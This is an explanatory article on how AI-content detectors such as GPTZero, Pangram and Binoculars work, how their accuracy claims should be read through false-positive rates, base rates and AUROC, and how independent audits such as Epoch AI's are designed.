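# How accurate and robust AI detection tools are, and what audits show about their failures

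## What are AI detection tools, and how do they reach a verdict?

An AI detection tool, or detector, is a classifier that estimates whether a text, image, video or sound recording came from a generative model or from a person. The model that produced a piece of AI content is called its generator. Researchers were building text detectors by 2019, and the work multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

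The simplest AI detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, in this case human and AI. It examines only the finished text and has no access to drafts or keystrokes. A plagiarism checker, as Barlow explains in *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*, searches existing writing for a match, which a teacher can then compare with the text. A detector infers its verdict from wording and structure, so the teacher has no matching source to check it against.

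### From document to verdict

One example is GPTZero, a commercial detector whose makers have published how it processes a document (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *GPTZero*). The software first cleans the text, for instance by stripping stray whitespace. If the text is too long for the classifier to process at once, the software splits it into windows that do not overlap. The classifier then gives each window three probabilities, for Human, AI and Mixed (text with wording from both a person and a model), and gives each sentence its own probability. The software combines the window results into one result for the whole document, adjusts that result with a "remapping" function meant to reduce false accusations, and displays a label.

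How a detector combines the scores from different windows of text can matter a lot. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as options, but don't say which one GPTZero uses. One suspicious window in ten raises the average only slightly but determines the maximum.

The basic parts of every detector are a score and a threshold. The detector gives each item a score and calls it AI if the score is above the threshold. Some detectors have two thresholds. EditLens, which has a middle category for AI-edited text, treats a score below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as AI-generated, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). Two texts with nearly identical scores, such as 0.62 and 0.64, can therefore get different labels.

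Users may add their own cut-offs. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), researchers ran whole books through Pangram, another commercial detector, which returns a label and a score for each window of text. They then computed the share of windows in each book with any label other than "Human Written". A share of zero meant no AI text, a share up to 25% meant light AI text, and a higher share meant substantial AI text. The researchers chose the 25% cut-off themselves.

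A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-made item that it flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI-made item that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold tends to reduce false negatives but increase false positives. Suppose two essays by students score 0.05 and 0.40, and two by a chatbot score 0.35 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags neither student's essay but misses one of the chatbot's. With a threshold of 0.30, it flags both chatbot essays but also one student's. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the two groups' scores overlap.

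Where to put the line is thus partly a judgement about which error does more harm. GPTZero's makers tune its output towards false negatives, which Barlow describes as the less harmful kind. The reason is easy to see in a case that The Independent recounts in *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, got a zero and lost her scholarship after a detector flagged a paper on which she had used Grammarly, a spell-checker that the university itself recommended. (Whether that was a false positive in the strict sense depends on whether a spell-checker's suggestions count as AI writing, which is a real difficulty with the two-class scheme.)

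A detector's score is easy to misread. Adam and colleagues point out that "50% AI" from a two-class detector might mean certainty that half of the text is AI, or uncertainty about all of it. GPTZero has a Mixed category to distinguish these cases. The AI probability in its reports expresses how likely a classification is, so "80%" does not mean that a model wrote four-fifths of the essay.

### Likelihood methods

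Text detectors fall into two main families. The older family, likelihood methods, measures how predictable a text is. A language model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. A likelihood method looks up the probability of each token in a finished text. If the probabilities are high throughout, the text resembles something a model would write.

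The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after the tokens before it. In words: take the logarithm of each probability, average them, flip the sign and undo the logarithm. Here is the calculation for "The dog chased the ball", with each word as one token and invented probabilities.

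| Word | Probability given the words before it | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| chased | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ball | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to 9.21 and averages 1.84. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 6.3, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely words. If "priest", with a probability of 0.0002, replaces "ball", the perplexity rises to about 25, and a crude detector becomes more likely to label the text as human-written.

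GPTZero began with this measure and burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies over a document. People tend to mix plain sentences with odd ones, while model output stays more even. On its help page, *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company says as a rule of thumb that text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be written by a person, but warns that there is no absolute scale.

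Perplexity on its own is a poor guide to whether a text was written by a person or a model. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unremarkable given the request, but a detector receives only the answer, and putting "capybara" next to "astrophysicist" gives it a high perplexity, which makes it look human. Human writing can also have low perplexity. Language models can easily predict the wording of the Declaration of Independence because it appears so often in their training data, and *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), by the founders of Pangram, cites it as a human text on which perplexity methods fail.

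The better likelihood methods therefore use a comparison: are these words more predictable than one would expect at this point in this text? DetectGPT, from 2023, made about a hundred slightly reworded copies of a passage and checked whether the original had a higher probability than the copies. That worked fairly well but meant running a large model about a hundred times for each passage. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a shortcut and described it in *Fast-DetectGPT*. They leave the passage as it is and, at each position, draw alternative words from the model's own list. An example in *Glimpse* (2024) gives an idea of such a list: after the word "President", the probabilities are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the remainder spread over other words. The draws at different positions are independent of each other, so the alternatives need not form sensible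 sentences, and a single run of the scoring model is enough to score all of them. By default the method draws 10,000 alternatives. Its score is

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where log *p*(*x*) is the log-probability of the real passage and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the alternatives. So *d* is the number of standard deviations by which the real wording beats the alternatives. Bao and colleagues measured values around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. On their test set the whole computation took 233 seconds, against 79,113 for DetectGPT.

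Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, gets its yardstick from a second language model. The first step is ordinary log-perplexity under one model. The second is "cross-perplexity", which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model's probabilities, at each position in the same text. The score is the ratio of the two:

$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}}$$

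A strange topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. The score then mostly reflects how far the author's word choices depart from a model's. Human text averages around 1, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below that threshold, so Binoculars correctly labeled it as machine text.

Dividing by cross-perplexity does not help with famous texts, however. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the tool classified three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They regard this as consistent behaviour for a tool that measures how likely a similar language model would be to produce a text. That description seems fair, but a text can be very likely under a model even if no model wrote it, which is the basic limitation of this family of detectors.

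Companies that sell access to their models often don't release the full probabilities, so a likelihood detector has to use an open model as a stand-in. The method assumes that language models are similar enough to substitute for one another because they learned from much the same human writing. Adam and colleagues blame ageing stand-ins for the poor results of open-source likelihood detectors on scientific abstracts and reviews written by recent models.

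### Trained classifiers

The second family of detectors learns from labelled examples. A developer takes a pretrained language model, often a fairly small one such as RoBERTa, and trains it on many texts labelled "human" or "AI", adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. Nobody specifies which features should count. OpenAI built detectors for its GPT-2 model on RoBERTa, and Bao and colleagues used them as a point of comparison. OpenAI later released a public classifier but withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy, as Emi and Spero recount.

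Most of the difficulty in training a classifier is choosing the examples. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the AI texts are essays, the classifier will learn to tell reviews from essays. Emi and Spero address this with what they call mirror prompts. They started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that the pool would contain almost no AI text. For a human document in the training set, they had a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length. If the document was a three-star review of a café, the prompt asked for a three-star review of that café with the same number of words. They also removed giveaways such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay", since the classifier would otherwise learn to rely on little else. Later rounds of training add human documents that an earlier version had wrongly flagged.

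Some of what such a classifier picks up is vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that "notably" is about 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. The classifier bases its verdict on a great many such regularities together, not on any single word, and nobody has named most of them.

Likelihood methods and trained classifiers have roughly opposite weaknesses. Likelihood methods need no examples of the generator's text, so researchers call them "zero-shot", and they can carry over to models their developers didn't have in mind. Trained classifiers tend to do better on the kinds of text in their training data and worse on unfamiliar kinds. Some tools combine the two by training a small classifier on word probabilities. Commercial tools have moved towards trained classifiers. GPTZero replaced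 perplexity and burstiness with a trained network in autumn 2023, and Pangram's detector has been a trained network since its 2024 report.

### Images, video and audio

Detectors for other media are also mostly trained classifiers, but they measure physical traces rather than verbal ones. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*, which reports on work at the Vector Institute in Canada, lists the main ones. A face pasted onto real footage leaves blending traces along the join. Generators leave patterns in an image's frequency content (its mix of coarse and fine detail) that are often invisible to the eye but clear in a mathematical analysis. In video, the picture may flicker from frame to frame or a person's features may drift. Some detectors check for natural blinking, or for the faint changes in skin colour with each heartbeat.

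Audio detectors commonly convert a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Synthetic speech can leave artefacts there, such as missing energy at high frequencies or overly smooth transitions between sounds.

Many of these signs date from a period when most fakes were face-swaps. The Vector Institute researchers argue that none of the visual signs is still reliable. Newer generators produce the entire frame, so there is no join between a swapped face and the original image, and they reproduce motion and even bodily signals much better. A detector also needs the traces it looks for to survive compression and re-encoding during a video call or social media upload, which the researchers consider the least tested assumption.

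### Watermarks and provenance records

Unlike all of these methods, watermarking and provenance checks depend on help from the generator's maker. With a text watermark of the kind that Emi and Spero describe, the generator favours a secret set of "green" tokens as it writes, and anyone who knows the set can check whether the text contains more of them than chance would explain. A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from, attached to it by the camera or the generating software. An intact watermark or record can be much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but a missing one shows very little, because many generators add neither, paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and a file can lose its record when it is copied or re-saved. Hans and colleagues call watermarking "preemptive detection", since only whoever controls the generator can set it up. A teacher with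 a suspicious essay usually has no watermark or record to check, and can only use a detector.

### Who uses detectors, and why outside tests are necessary

Teachers are among the largest groups of users. In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, 43% of US teachers of grades six to twelve said they had used AI detection tools in the 2024/25 school year, The Independent reports. The online publishing platform Substack now uses Pangram, and CNN uses GPTZero, according to Barlow. Researchers use detectors to measure how much AI text is in circulation. In a finding that GPTZero quotes on its website, one team applied GPTZero and Binoculars to 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and estimated that as many as 5% contained significant AI-generated content.

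Most of these users cannot inspect the tool they rely on. Adam and colleagues describe the general design of GPTZero but keep proprietary its architecture, its settings and the proportions of some of the training data, which change between releases. Makers can also update a detector without notice, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, recorded the exact version of each. Its write-up still describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, which the company says it had abandoned more than two years earlier. The mistake is understandable, since Barlow, writing on GPTZero's own website, reports the change of method but still calls perplexity a key indicator of AI-generated text.

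The makers publish test results, but these are hard to reconcile. In Pangram's 2024 comparison, by Emi and Spero, Pangram was 99% accurate, and neither GPTZero nor a third detector, Originality.ai, reached 95%. In GPTZero's 2026 comparison, by Adam and colleagues, GPTZero matched or beat Pangram and Originality.ai on every type of English text tested. Each result may be correct for its date and its documents, but each company chose the documents for its own test.

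A user can't settle the matter by running two detectors either. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The tools disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Pangram may have flagged too much or GPTZero may have missed too much, and only a test on articles of known origin could show which.

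## What does a claim of 99% accuracy mean?

Detector makers advertise percentages that look alike but often measure different things. Pangram claimed 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for version 3.0 of its detector, a figure nobody outside the company had verified, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. GPTZero advertises 99.9% on its home page, while *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, by Adam and Cui, reports 99.76% and a false alarm rate of 0.08% on human texts. Turnitin instead states a limit on its detector's false alarms, which is under 1% of documents and under 4% of sentences, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026).

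Turnitin's two limits can both be true, but they mean very different things to a student. If the detector flags 4% of human-written sentences, a fifty-sentence essay written without AI will have two flagged sentences on average. The chance of at least one is 87% if the errors are independent.

The error rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. Pangram's maker reported that version 3.0 labelled 0.0064% of human essays, or about 1 in 15,000, as "fully AI-generated". It labelled about another 0.15% as slightly or moderately AI-assisted. Counting any AI label against the student therefore gives an error rate about 25 times as high as counting only the strongest label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same effect on real applications from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled those essays AI, but GPTZero's false alarms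 rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident ones.

Even one company's claims may not be comparable over time. In The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram says that Pangram 4, from July 2026, catches 99.66% of AI texts and misses one-sixth as many as its predecessor. That would mean the predecessor missed about 2% on the newer test, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier claim of 99.98% unless it changed the test or the way it counts.

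### Accuracy depends on the mix of the test set

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that a detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-made items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the rest. Accuracy is the share of all items that get the right label, so it blends the two kinds of success according to how common AI items are in the test:

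$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

Here π is the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made.

GPTZero's test sets contain 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts for each kind of writing, so π, the share of AI texts, is one half. GPTZero caught 99.60% of the AI texts and correctly classified 99.92% of the human texts, which average out to the advertised accuracy of 99.76%. Adam and Cui also tested Grammarly's detector, which wrongly flagged the same share of human texts, 0.08%, but caught only 76.53% of the AI texts, for an accuracy of 88.23%. If only 5% of the texts had been AI-made, Grammarly's detector would have scored 98.75% with the same error rates, and a program that labels every text human would have scored 95%.

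For a set of texts altered to evade detection, the same page lists Originality.ai with an FPR of 0.00%, a TPR of 57.30% and an accuracy of 57.30%. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, those rates would give an accuracy of about 79%. When the FPR is zero, accuracy can equal the TPR only if every text was AI-made, so Originality.ai's accuracy figure probably comes from the AI texts alone. If so, it is not comparable with the 83.64% that the page gives for Pangram.

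Unlike accuracy, the FPR and TPR don't depend on the ratio of human to AI items, so together they are more useful. But neither is very informative alone. A detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero, and a maker can lower the FPR by raising the threshold, though the detector will then tend to miss more AI text. According to the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, Turnitin acknowledged this trade-off when it launched its detector in 2023, saying it would rather miss some questionable material than accuse someone falsely.

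### How often is a flag right?

A teacher with a flagged essay has a different question from the one that the FPR answers. The FPR is the chance of a flag if the essay is human. The teacher needs to know the chance that the essay is AI if there is a flag, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

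Take 10,000 papers and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| | 10% of papers are AI-written | 1% of papers are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI papers flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human papers | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Human papers flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI-written papers are rare, it has few to catch, but the number of human-written papers it could wrongly flag hardly changes. If 1% of papers are AI-written, slightly more than half of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

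Makers publish the bottom row of this table as precision, and GPTZero's is 99.93%. That figure also comes from a test in which half the texts are AI-made. If only 1% were AI-made, GPTZero's own error rates would give a precision of about 93%, which is still good but means that one in fourteen flagged students would be innocent.

Vanderbilt University did a simpler version of this calculation before it disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) explains that it submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so at the company's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the tool could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as AI-written. The estimate treats all the papers as human-written, which is reasonable because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Nobody counted actual cases, and the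 estimate depends heavily on the claimed rate. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) cites a Turnitin white paper that gives a rate of 0.51% for academic writing, which would mean about 380 papers, and claims a rate of 0.004% for Pangram on academic essays, which would mean three.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged adds up over a degree. Someone who submits forty honest papers to a detector with an FPR of 1% has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the results are independent. In practice, a student's style carries over from one paper to the next, so fewer students are probably flagged, but repeatedly.

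The base rate itself is usually unknown, and the share of flagged items is a poor substitute for it. In the second column of the table, the detector flags 189 papers out of 10,000, or 1.89%, when only 1% are AI-written. If the error rates are known, the calculation can run backwards:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

With the numbers above, this is (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), which gives back the 1%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a much more elaborate form of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, with separate error rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The correction is sensitive to the error rates used. If they had included test texts similar to one detector's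 training data, that detector's TPR on English AI text would have appeared to be 90% instead of 73%, and they would have underestimated the amount of AI text by roughly a fifth.

### How many texts stand behind the figure?

A test on a finite number of texts gives an estimate of the error rate, and the estimate is rough when errors are rare. Epoch AI ran 495 human passages through Pangram and got no false alarms, but the true FPR could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁵. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so the test rules out rates above about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, but it can't rule out lower ones. When a test produces no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of texts gives approximately this upper limit.

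The passages weren't fully independent either, because Epoch AI took five from each author. A detector that wrongly flags one passage because of its author's style may flag the other four too. In the extreme case where an author's passages always get the same label, the test has only 99 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 3%.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for both Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is higher than the rate Vanderbilt used to estimate that 750 papers would be wrongly flagged.

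Differences in the makers' own comparisons can also depend on just a few texts. GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.08% is an average over four kinds of writing, with 1,000 human texts each and three false alarms in total. Pangram, at 0.10% in the same comparison, had four. The 95% interval for three errors in 4,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.2%, so a difference of one text doesn't show which product is less likely to flag human writing. The difference in true positive rate on the same material, 99.60% against 95.66%, is far too large to be sampling error.

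Testing Pangram's more recent claims takes many more texts. To show that Pangram 4's false positive rate is below the claimed one in 24,000, a tester would need about 72,000 independent human texts with no false positives. The company does have material on that scale. Emi describes sets of 10,000 to 10 million texts from before ChatGPT that Pangram keeps out of training.

But a larger sample only narrows the uncertainty for texts like those in the sample. Emi reports that Pangram wrongly flags 0.004% of academic essays and 0.23% of recipes, a rate almost sixty times as high. An "overall" false positive rate therefore depends on which human texts were tested, just as accuracy depends on the share of AI texts. Emi also reports that GPTZero flagged 2.01% of the human documents in one of Pangram's internal tests, 25 times the rate GPTZero later reported for itself. The two tests used different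 versions of GPTZero and different documents, and sampling error can't explain the gap between their results.

Visokay and colleagues set the threshold for an open version of Pangram's detector so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark (a fixed, shared collection of labelled items). But it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from 2019 to 2021, which contain almost no AI text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered by website, so the researchers suspected that page templates triggered them more than the writing did.

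### Comparing detectors: AUROC and strict thresholds

Two detectors may have thresholds in different places, which makes their error rates awkward to compare. One may have a lower FPR and the other a higher TPR simply because their makers weighed the errors differently. A common way around this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the probability that a random AI item gets a higher score than a random human item:

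$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{AI}} > s_{\text{human}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The formula has no threshold, so AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks items.

That is also its weakness, because it averages over thresholds that no university would use. For accusations of misconduct, only the strict end of the curve matters, and researchers measure it with the TPR at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of human texts, then count what share of AI texts it catches. Here are two invented detectors, tested on 100 human and 100 AI texts.

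| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts that outscore all 100 human texts | 70 | 0 |
| AI texts that outscore exactly 95 human texts | 0 | 100 |
| AI texts that outscore exactly 50 human texts | 30 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 70% | 0% |

Detector B has the better AUROC because it scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one 95% of the time. Yet five human texts score above every AI text. If only one false alarm is allowed, the threshold must be above the other four human texts, and therefore above every AI text, so the detector catches nothing. Detector A ranks nearly a third of the AI texts no better than chance, but it catches the other 70 without flagging any human text.

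A detector with a clearly higher AUROC may catch no more AI text at the threshold in use. On RAID, a large public benchmark of human and AI texts, Visokay and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.939 for the open Pangram model and at most 0.871 for the other open detectors they tested. But at the thresholds they used, the Pangram model caught 72.0% of fully AI-generated English texts, while Binoculars, a likelihood method that uses two language models, caught 72.7%.

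A high AUROC can also go with a badly placed threshold. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model polish research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and asked whether detectors could separate the results from the originals. Pangram's AUROC was 0.98, but with the cut-off at 0.50 it flagged only 64% of the polished abstracts and none of the originals. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. (Whether a university should want to catch polished abstracts is another matter.)

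### Fixing the tolerable error first

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, turn the strict threshold into a rule for decisions, which they call a policy cap. An institution first decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag, say *c* = 0.5%. It then adjusts every detector's threshold τ to meet that limit on texts like its own, and compares how much AI text they still catch:

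$$\max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{TPR}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) \le c$$

The more common way to choose a threshold, which Jabarian and Imas also use, is to maximise TPR minus FPR. This treats a percentage point of false positives as exactly as bad as a percentage point of missed AI text. A threshold with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would beat one with 80% and 0.1%, although the first wrongly flags fifty times as many people. With a cap on the FPR, the institution has to state how harmful it considers false positives before it sees which product wins. In Jabarian and Imas's comparison of four detectors, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

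A university can base its cap on the number of false alarms it would accept. If it receives 75,000 papers a year, as Vanderbilt did, and would accept ten being wrongly flagged, its cap is about 0.013%. To confirm that a detector meets this cap, it would need to test more than 22,000 human-written papers without a false alarm. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human-written passages, including 100 restaurant reviews, and a single false alarm among those reviews would be a rate of 1%. Setting a cap also requires access to the detector's raw scores, and the experience of Visokay and colleagues suggests that a detector that meets a cap on one collection of texts may not meet it on the next.

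Adjusting thresholds to each kind of text matters because the same score can mean different things in different genres. Jabarian and Imas calculated the threshold that best separated human from AI texts in each genre. For Pangram it was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 0.2362 for news, and for Originality.ai it was 0.0032 for novels and 0.7202 for résumés. Some of this variation is harmless, because when human and AI scores are far apart, any threshold between them works equally well. But the variation is a good reason not to read a score as a probability.

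A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of AI-made items, so that about 80% of items with a score of 0.8 are AI-made. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) checked this for Pangram 4.1 by plotting the share of AI-written documents at each level of its score, and found that the detector was rarely wrong when it reported AI. But calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated in a test where half the texts are AI-made. AI texts are then four times as likely as human ones to get that score. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the odds that an essay with this score is AI-written are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

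### Can a second detector confirm a flag?

Teachers often respond to a flag by trying another tool. How much this helps depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a result is for an AI text than for a human one. For a flag, this is the TPR divided by the FPR, so the detector in the base-rate example has a ratio of 90% / 1% = 90. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With one AI paper in a hundred, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, which is equivalent to the 48% probability in the table.

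If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the paper, the odds can be multiplied by 90 again only if the detectors' errors are independent given the true origin of the text. Among human papers, a false alarm from one detector must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same must hold for correct detections among AI papers. Under those conditions, the odds would be about 82 to 1, or nearly 99%.

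In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 papers are AI-written. If the two detectors' errors are independent, both flag 81 of the AI papers and one human paper. But the second detector might also flag half of the human papers that the first wrongly flags, perhaps because both react to the same formal style. Both then flag about 50 human papers along with the 81 AI papers, and a double flag is right only 62% of the time. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second verdict adds nothing, and a double flag is right 48% of the time, the same as a single flag.

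Some of the best evidence on shared errors comes from the web study, in which Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model with Binoculars on a very large sample of human text, 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would have falsely flagged the same page 5,422 times. The actual number was 5,278, which is very close. This makes sense because one is a trained classifier and the other a likelihood method, and they share neither training data nor design. The average could still hide some overlap in particular kinds of writing, since Binoculars had more false alarms than the Pangram model on .gov and .edu sites and fewer on .com sites. The result also may not hold for student essays, which differ from web pages.

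AI texts that one of the two detectors missed were more likely to be missed by the other, with a correlation of 0.27 on RAID. A second "human" verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Detectors from the same company had more misses in common. Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the company's open model had missed, but only 4% of those that the open model had caught. The researchers left the commercial detector out of their main estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

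The available comparisons of Pangram and GPTZero, the pair a teacher is most likely to try, mostly measure agreement. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.764 on the 1,000 newspaper articles described earlier, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Karr and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.5 on research abstracts, which fell to about 0.2 after a humanizer (software that rewrites text to avoid detection) had processed them. We can't tell from agreement alone whether a flag from both detectors is reliable, because two detectors that made identical mistakes would always agree. We would also need to know how often both flag the same human-written texts.

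Evidence that doesn't come from a detector is less likely to share a detector's errors. Emi and Spero strongly discourage deciding academic misconduct cases on Pangram's result alone. Vanderbilt University suggests looking for invented sources and comparing the paper with the student's earlier work. Invented sources are useful evidence because a student whose formal style fools a detector is still unlikely to cite a book that doesn't exist. Earlier work can test the flag more directly, because if the detector also flags an essay the student wrote by hand in an exam room, the student's style is a likely cause.

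## How is an audit of a detector carried out?

An audit is a test of a finished detector by someone other than its maker, using items of known origin. The auditor collects human-made items, generates matching items with AI models, runs both sets through the detector and counts the errors. The auditor's choices at every step can raise or lower the error rates, even though the detector stays the same.

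Epoch AI's June 2026 test of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai is a good example of these steps because it is small and its write-up gives the count behind every percentage. The results were as follows.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt (of 297) | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitated style (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
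| Imitated fiction missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitated blogs missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitated scientific writing missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

### Collecting human texts

Epoch AI's human texts are 495 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 well-known authors divided equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. A coding agent (an AI program that carries out multi-step computer tasks) picked authors who had published a lot before 2022. It copied five passages by each author from archived web pages or the sources of scientific papers, then checked their wording and publication dates. All the passages predate ChatGPT, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

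An audit needs accurate labels because a wrong label can turn a correct flag into a false positive. If one "human" text in a thousand is really AI, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is more than some makers claim for their products. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, pooled 24 public datasets to compare general-purpose chatbots with trained detectors, but couldn't trust all the "human" labels. Some web texts from before 2022 had AI-written summaries attached, and others were machine-translated spam. They calculated false positive rates only on 9,687 English documents whose labels they trusted.

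For recent texts, there may be no trustworthy labels. Desai and colleagues also tested the chatbots on 1,000 new articles from the news, using Pangram's verdicts as the reference because they had nothing better. The chatbots flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had called human. These could be false alarms or AI articles that Pangram missed, since a test that takes its labels from a detector measures only agreement with that detector.

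Visokay and colleagues had a similar doubt about old web pages. Their open version of Pangram's detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 pages from before ChatGPT. To check whether these were early machine text or false positives, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on the same 20,100 pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593, so the open model was probably wrong. That inference is a little weaker if Pangram 4 was trained on some of those pages labeled "human".

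The same worry applies to any audit that uses old texts, since a detector's training data probably contains the work of well-known bloggers and authors. A detector that has memorised a text could classify it correctly even if it is bad at telling human writing from AI writing.

*Scanning for Pangram errors* tested whether Pangram has a low false positive rate on books because it has memorised them. For the test, the moderator of an online romance-book community bought 45 old books that had no digital edition on Amazon or archive.org, cut off the spines and scanned the pages. Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained text that the text-recognition software had made up, including a table in Chinese on a blank page. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the low false positive rate.

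### Generating AI texts to match

Epoch AI showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five real passages by an author and asked each model for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choosing. It then wrote a basic prompt on the subject of that piece, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model. With 99 authors and three models, this came to 297 passages of each kind. The two passages in each pair share a subject and a model, so the subject can't explain why detectors missed one kind so much more often.

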